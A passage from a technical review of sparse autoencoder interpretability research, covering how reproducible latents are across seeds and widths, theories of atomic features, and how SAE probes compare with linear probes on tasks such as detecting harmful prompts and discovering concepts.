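The best one-to-one pairing is 1 with P, 2 with Q and 3 with R, for a total similarity of 1.95. The average similarity is 0.65, but only one of the three latents has a match if a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour would put both 1 and 2 with P, and two of the three would have a match. In real SAEs the two pairing rules give nearly the same results. The choice of measure matters more, because some researchers report the average similarity and others report the share of latents with a match.

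### How many latents reappear

Early results suggested that retraining finds mostly the same latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and described its training runs as robust to the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of latents in ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 small had a counterpart above 0.7 in another SAE of the same width.

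Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got much lower figures. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.7 or more. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

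Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Overlap fell with SAE width and with the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Latents that many runs shared had better explanation scores on average, but some latents without a match also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. A good explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear, and a single run misses many latents that people could interpret.

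Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured repeatability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match ÷ 95

The average was about 0.75. Most latents were near one of the extremes, so Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They also compared designs:

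| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

Some of the ReLU design's advantage in stability comes with worse reconstruction, but the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 had more stable latents than the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and reconstructed the activations about as well. After longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable.

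Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

They then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. The random model's latents could still get high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random transformers. Repeatability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which detection scores did not reliably do, at least for this one small model. Both models were given the same text, so structure in the text alone doesn't explain why so many of the trained model's latents reappear.

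### Different axes for the same region

A latent that has no match in a retrained autoencoder can still describe something in the model. Two autoencoders can represent the same subspace with different sets of directions, so that no latent in one matches a latent in the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents occupied roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. In a synthetic test, they planted 80 features with independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25, although the runs agreed much better on the plane itself. The test shows that this mechanism is enough to cause instability.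 They don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent, and 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is still a very large region.

Some features may need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues, in which a group of GPT-2 latents together reconstructed the days of the week as a cycle. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, and an SAE has three latents in that plane, with directions 120° apart. Rotating all three directions by one day, or 51.4°, gives a second SAE with exactly the same loss, because the rotation moves each day to the position of the next. But the closest directions between the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so none of the latents match by the usual threshold. Both SAEs describe the cycle correctly, but no single latent in either one is the model's variable for the day of the week.

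Paulo and Belrose suggest that runs may differ because they split such features into different sets of linear directions. Matching latents one by one can't show whether an unmatched latent is one of these directions or describes nothing.

### Consistency as a target

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have accepted low agreement too readily. They want consistency across runs to become a standard measure, because a circuit or label that depends on one random start is hard for others to check or reuse. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

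Song and colleagues measured agreement as the MCC between two trained SAEs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents had a match, and they had chosen the training settings that gave the highest score. Still, about 83% of the pairs in one comparison had a similarity above 0.58, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain why they found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose. The SAEs that Song and colleagues trained were also half as wide and came from a different part of the model, both of which could raise agreement.

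Latents that fired more often were more consistent. Average similarity rose from 0.51 for latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. Pairs with similar directions also had similar explanations. A language model rated how alike the two explanations were on a ten-point scale, giving 8.3 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

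Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, the reverse of what the other two groups found. Their average includes latents that rarely fire, and their ReLU SAEs had many more of these, which probably explains at least part of the disagreement. How designs rank on consistency therefore depends on how researchers treat such latents.

In their synthetic tests, consistency between runs usually rose and fell with recovery of the planted features, but it could be much lower than recovery. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, the MCC was 0.95 against the planted features and only 0.77 between runs. Only the comparison between runs includes the 80 surplus latents, so an SAE can contain an accurate latent for nearly every planted feature and still look inconsistent.

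### When only one answer is possible

Song and colleagues base their optimism on a theorem from dictionary learning. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most k directions from a fixed list. Suppose also no two different combinations of k or fewer directions give the same vector, a requirement they call the spark condition. Then, with enough suitably varied examples, any other list that meets the same conditions and reproduces the examples exactly must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale.

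This result holds even when there are far more directions than dimensions. However, an SAE for a language model doesn't meet its conditions. It leaves some reconstruction error, and nobody knows the true k or whether every feature is a single direction. The set of examples in the theorem is also enormous:

number of examples = k × (number of ways to choose k directions from the list)²

For 16,384 directions with k = 32, the formula gives about 10²⁰⁰ examples. That many are sufficient but not necessary. In the smallest synthetic test, with 16 features and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 with 50,000.

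The theorem also covers only solutions that fit perfectly, which training may not find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the shape of the loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. Two runs can therefore stop at different inferior solutions even if the best solution is unique.

### SAEs of different widths

Width is another choice that shouldn't change the model's features. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, by which they mean a list that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They tested completeness by *stitching*, which moves latents from one SAE into another:

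1. Add a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measure the reconstruction error.
2. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues call it *novel*.
3. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something, so take out the similar latents in the narrower SAE and put this one in their place.

Stitching adds latents from one SAE to another and measures the change in error. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" classified most latents in the wider SAE by whether their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the narrower one was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with an SAE of 768 latents, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 latents to the narrower SAE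 reduced its error by almost 10%, so the narrower SAE was incomplete. The same was true at each increase in size up to 12,288 latents. Stitching can't show that any SAE is complete, only that one is missing something.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. GPT-4o mini was given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own explanation out of five. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

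Training for sparsity can favour such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each pair such as "blue square", can do it with one active at a time, so a wider SAE can lower its L0 by learning combinations.

But a direction that a meta-SAE can split might still be a single variable in the model. For example, the model may have one variable for Einstein whose direction is partly aligned with those of related subjects. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-latent for a capital E suggests a third possibility, absorption, in which case SAE training produced the combination.

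### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offered a more hopeful account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every representation is a sparse sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, which they call atoms. They also assume that different sparse combinations stay clearly distinguishable, and that every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary freely.

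From this they prove that no exact description can use fewer than K directions per input, and that an exact description with a shorter list of directions must use at least 2K on some inputs. The coloured shapes don't meet the condition on strengths, because a colour or shape is either present or absent, so nine combined latents can describe them more sparsely than the original six.

Real SAEs have too few latents and some error, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result for that case. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

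pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … )

Here the atoms are ordered from most to least frequent, pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and C is an unknown constant. The guarantee requires that the SAE have the right sparsity and a loss close to the best possible, and that each atom often occur without any given other one. It is a weak guarantee. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, the SAEs recovered far more than the guaranteed number.

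The theory predicts that many latents in narrow SAEs will persist in wider ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had a match above 0.7 in all five wider SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while directions from principal component analysis rarely matched.

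A general latent can disappear and come back as SAEs get wider. In an SAE with 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of examples beginning with "ab". The rate fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and rose to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs had a higher L0, which supports the view that much splitting comes from allowing too few active latents.

These results conflict less with the low agreement in other studies than they seem to. About 3,000 latents persist, or 2% of the widest SAE, and they tend to be common ones. A growing set of common latents could reappear every time while most rare ones differ. The tests also varied width and training text, not just the seed, and nobody has yet repeated them on an ordinary language model's internal activations.

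### Other models and other phrases

If features reflect something general about language, different language models might share them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of latents for four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. During training, the models process the same passages and use the same active latents, and the latent values from one model must also help reconstruct the activations of the others.

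The shared SAE kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved. When active latents were selected separately for each model, their values agreed across models much better than those of separately trained SAEs did after their latents were matched. This makes it practical to reuse descriptions of latents across models, but it is weaker evidence that the models have the same features, because the training loss rewards agreement. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared set of latents can be learned.

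Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked at repeatability within a single SAE. If latents stand for separate properties, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should add latents for yellow and keep those for shovel. They built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

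Some of these losses may be correct. For example, a latent for a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's processing, so the information may have been present and then moved or changed. The result is evidence against reading the active latents as a plain list of an object's properties, whether or not another seed would find the same latents.

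### Errors that every run repeats

Retraining exposes errors that vary with the random start, but not errors that the training loss favours every time. In the two-feature example of absorption, two SAEs could learn identical latents for "short", even though each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the feature itself.

Choosing L0 only by agreement between seeds could also make latents more repeatable but less accurate. TopK SAEs for GPT-2 became more consistent as L0 fell from 80 to 32, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that most public SAEs already have too low an L0, which mixes features together.

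SAEs can also have matching latents partly because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope did so. Matches between those SAEs, for example across neighbouring layers, may therefore be partly due to their initial weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across their runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones and performed comparably on SAEBench. Selecting latents this way filters out those that arise by chance from a single seed, but it would keep a latent that absorbs part of another feature in every run.

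## The disagreement over what legible activation patterns show

Hardly anyone disputes that many SAE latents fire on texts with an obvious theme. Researchers disagree on what this shows about the language model, and on whether SAEs can be worth using even if it shows nothing.

### Who holds what

Anthropic researchers made the original case for taking legible latents seriously. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that latents are better units of analysis than neurons, and Templeton and colleagues argued similarly for a much larger model in 2024. Besides legibility, both groups looked at how specific a latent was and whether its effects fitted its description. On this view, a latent would be unlikely to pass all these checks without corresponding to something in the model.

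Peng and colleagues, who developed the theory of atomic features, give a reason to expect such a correspondence. Someone with a small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". On most days they could then use one word instead of two, but to describe a tree in a forest, they would need "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better if the person often sees one without the other. An SAE also has a limited list of latents and can use only a few at a time, so it should tend to learn the model's own common features instead of arbitrary mixtures.

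Korznikov and colleagues object to the evidence, not to SAEs themselves. Their frozen baselines did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on the usual tests, so they argue that passing those tests may be necessary but isn't sufficient. They would consider it stronger evidence if a new design beat the frozen baselines by a wide margin.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the poor performance of SAEs to their design and training, because SAEs did worse than linear probes even on synthetic data where every feature was a direction. They argue that the test was fair even though the SAEs had fewer latents than there were features, since a good design would have to cope with that in a real model too.

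In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed judging SAEs by their usefulness. They doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a model's true concepts, and they aren't sure such concepts exist. They argue that if SAEs are to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods can't. The team had invested heavily in SAEs. An earlier Google DeepMind update listed scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science as the two main goals.

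In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) say they think SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on a concept the researcher has already named, but a powerful way to find concepts nobody thought to look for. Three of them also wrote the theory of atomic features, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

Several of these positions are compatible. Someone could think that current scores prove little, that better training would help, and that SAEs are already good for exploration. The main disagreements are over how much we can learn about the model from a legible latent, and whether simpler methods work just as well for exploration.

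### The argument from legibility

One can write the argument for taking a legible latent as evidence of a real concept as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The latent fires on texts that share a property.
2. The match isn't a product of searching through many latents for one that fits.
3. A latent would be unlikely to fire this way unless the model represented the property.
4. So the model probably represents the property.

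The first premise may be false if the judge is too generous. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues describe a latent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms. The latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. It was also less active than in English on the phrase in every other language they tried. A judge who saw only English text would have had no reason to doubt the label. The first premise is true of this latent only if the property is "contains the English phrase", which is much narrower than the concept of a living room.

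Judges can also make the opposite mistake and misdescribe a latent that detects a concept well. GPT-4o described another latent as firing on the names of researchers and scientific authors, but that latent picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989.

Smith and colleagues point out that average scores can overstate an SAE's interpretability even when the judge is accurate. They imagine an SAE in which most latents each fire on one specific pair of words, while the few remaining latents reconstruct the whole activation vector uninterpretably. For a model with 2,304 dimensions and an SAE with 65,536 latents, the word-pair latents could make up 96% of the latents being averaged and give the SAE an excellent score. Yet a person looking at the latents active on an ordinary sentence would mostly see the uninterpretable ones. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights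 each latent by how often it fires. In the SAEs they tested, latents that fired more often tended to be less interpretable.

The second premise fails more easily than it might seem. Suppose each of 65,536 latents fires at random on half of all texts, and an experimenter has 16 texts, eight of which mention a concept. Each latent has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of firing on exactly those eight, so on average one will match perfectly by luck. Real latents fire less often and aren't independent, but the example shows why the experimenter should test the chosen latent on new texts, where a lucky match would do no better than guessing.

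A latent that predicts well on new texts may still respond to a property that is only correlated with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the latent that best identified headlines from the years of the Obama administration. The best one had an AUROC of 0.782 on test data, and its description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". Something about numbers must have differed between the two groups of headlines. No one would mistake this for an Obama latent, but the mistake would have been easy if the description had been vaguer or closer to politics.

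How a latent was selected matters less for a claim about that latent than for a claim about all of them. Bricken and colleagues chose an easy latent, the one for Arabic script. Their choice doesn't undermine the tests the latent passed, but the results can't be extended to the other 4,095 latents.

Whether the third premise holds depends on which property the latent appears to represent. Legible latents for particular tokens occur even in transformers with random weights, and a latent for an English phrase made of two common words probably needs little more than the tokens' identity. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues' latent for errors in code fired on a misspelled variable name but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Structure in the text is a much weaker rival explanation when a latent must respond to something the words alone don't determine. Retraining with different seeds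 also helps test that explanation, since most of the latents that reappeared across seeds in GPT-2 disappeared when the model's weights were random.

Even if all three premises hold, "represents" in the conclusion could mean only that the activations carry information about the property, which doesn't establish recovery or use. So legibility supports the Anthropic position best for abstract properties, and only when someone has checked the latent on text that wasn't used to select it.

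### Latents against ordinary probes

If latents match the concepts a model works with, a probe, or classifier, that uses a few relevant latents should need fewer examples than one that uses the whole activation vector. It should also have fewer irrelevant patterns to pick up. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows from another.

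They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, selected by the same rule as SAEBench's sparse probing. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, applied directly to the activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test set. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. They call this a "quiver of arrows". It avoids comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test set, which would favour whichever side had more attempts. Adding a method can lower the test score, because that method may win on the validation data by luck.

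Validation scores are unreliable when the labels are corrupted or the test texts differ in kind, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
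| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Logistic regression usually better |

The covariate shift result counts most against the idea that latents are the model's concepts, because a real concept should still apply when the wording changes. Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The probes might have included irrelevant latents, or the relevant latents might not have worked on the new texts. To test the first, they had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by relevance and then dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. The second explanation, which the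 living-room latent illustrates, seems to account for more of the drop.

An earlier study by Bricken and other Anthropic researchers (2024) had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a sample of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline an equivalent improvement, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. They also note that the Anthropic study used only one dataset, which could have been one of the few that favour SAEs.

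In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they wanted SAEs to do better. The need for strong baselines applies to any claim that latents are useful, including claims about discovery.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. If the problem is how SAEs are designed and trained, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, better designs should eventually close the gap. These results neither confirm that nor rule it out.

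### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues tried a task relevant to safety, detecting when a user intends harm. They used 4,046 prompts to train probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from a published set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from an ordinary instruction dataset. They also added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting its words.

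The important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the probes' training data. Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to have an advantage here, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in that data.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse. Probes that combined around 20 latents classified familiar prompts almost perfectly, but a gap remained on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

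They also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, so the probes were not limited to a few latents. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations on new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for generalising. This was also true of the SAEs with extra chat training, whose probes scored 0.039 lower.

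Smith and colleagues suspect that the failure has a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly at this task. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form or missed some of them. Its latents may also represent accidental cues as cleanly as real ones.

The linear probe's success fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's diagnosis, since a usable direction existed and the SAE didn't isolate it. But it doesn't prove the diagnosis, because the probe might combine many of the model's concepts into a direction that the model never uses.

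The DeepMind team decided to deprioritise basic SAE research, citing its own results, those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and studies of steering and unlearning. These aren't entirely separate judgements, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the probing paper. Smith and colleagues don't think SAEs are useless, but they suspect the field has invested too much in them. They advise researchers who continue to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on specific faults, and cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

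### Replies to the negative results

One reader replied to the DeepMind post that the comparison was unfair. Smith and colleagues started with a human concept and labelled examples, and a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding the direction that fits such labels. An SAE probe uses an imperfect reconstruction of the model's activations and can learn little that a linear probe can't. The model's own concept might also differ slightly from the human one. The reader's example is "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the dataset defines it. A latent that matched the model's concept perfectly would still score worse on the dataset's labels than a probe trained on them.

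This is a good reply if the question is whether latents match the model's features. The same reader suggests that a fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's own version of the concept should be more useful for that. The reply is a weaker defense of SAEs as practical detectors, because someone who wants to block harmful prompts cares about harmful intent, not the model's variant of it.

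Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a list of the model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. Losing to a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has failed to recover those representations. This latent's failure on French is stronger evidence that it doesn't capture the general concept.

A second reply concerns cases where labels are missing. One commenter, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gives an example much like SAEBench's SCR test, in which a profession classifier has come to rely on gender. A person can read the descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and ablate those they judge to concern gender, without any examples labelled by gender. A linear probe for gender would need those labels. The commenter acknowledges that deleting certain tokens also works well on that task, which makes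 it a weaker demonstration than it first seemed. Another reader doubts that labels would often be missing in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting them.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues try to explain why some studies of SAEs succeed and others fail. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher specifies the concept at the start, and there are many good methods for working with it. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find the concept, which may already be familiar to science. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

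Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text:

1. Turn each text, such as a news headline, into an embedding vector, and train an SAE on these vectors.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many readers clicked.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis.
4. Label the texts for the described concept and check whether the concept itself predicts the outcome.

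The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting of a language model and other alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva led that study, so the method's developers were evaluating their own work.

Unreliable latents do less harm here because the labels in step 4 don't depend on them. Even if a latent misses half the headlines about protests, the final test is still sound. In detection or steering, the same fault directly affects the result. Checking can rule out bad hypotheses, but it can't supply hypotheses that the SAE failed to suggest. The final test also needs a stricter threshold when there are many candidates. If 10,000 latents have no connection to the outcome, about 500 will pass a test at the 5% level, and about 25 of those will pass again on new data.

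The second example comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers, who used a close relative of SAEs. When a language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, the active latents included one for adding a number near 40 to one near 50 and another for a final digit of 5.

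Peng, Movva and colleagues treat this as the same kind of discovery, though it needs a different check. Labelling texts can confirm that a latent detects rabbits, but not that the model was using the latent to plan. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the plan by intervening on the model, a test that succeeds only if the latent affects the output as expected from the explanation.

People still disagree about whether SAEs are better at discovery than other methods. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. It separated the prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed the data and say they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

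Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. A latent for punctuation separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in a grammar test, but its activations often did not match the official labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of those sentences and rejected about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

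However, they could also find both problems by looking at the texts that a logistic regression scored highest. They already knew what to look for from the latents, so this doesn't show that they would have found the problems as quickly without an SAE. They also acknowledge that SAEs have an advantage in principle, because latents can separate cues that a classifier may combine into one direction. One commenter on the DeepMind post compares SAEs to clustering, which is often good for a first look at data but divides it in ways a person then has to correct. The commenter thinks it is still unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations.

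The divide between using SAEs to discover concepts and using them to act on known ones is also less sharp than the early negative results suggested. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues cite increasingly positive results on known concepts, including work on choosing better latents for steering. They present discovery as SAEs' clearest advantage, but don't rule out other uses.

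### What each use requires

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting latents for different purposes. The purposes in these studies don't all need the same claim to be true:

| Purpose | What has to be true of the latent | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a dataset | Legibility | Inspect the data |
| Suggesting hypotheses about text | Legibility | Label new texts and test the concept |
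| Monitoring prompts for harm | Detection accuracy, including on unfamiliar text | Compare with a linear probe on new kinds of prompt |
| Steering a model | An effect on the output that fits the description | Compare with prompting |
| Explaining how a model reached an answer | Legibility and use | Intervene where the latent is active |
| Listing everything a model represents | Recovery, for all the features that matter | No direct test exists |

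After its negative results, DeepMind kept SAEs for exploratory work, such as debugging strange behaviour, and recommended linear probes, which take little compute, for monitoring models for unsafe behaviour. In its study of rhyming and addition, Anthropic used latents to propose explanations and interventions to test them. Neither use requires every latent to be one of the model's own concepts.

The last purpose in the table is the most demanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post thinks many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. For them, the negative results are a serious setback. The commenter never expected that much and treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to the model's workings. For clustering, a latent that fires only on the English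 phrase "living room" can still be useful, as long as someone finds out what it misses.
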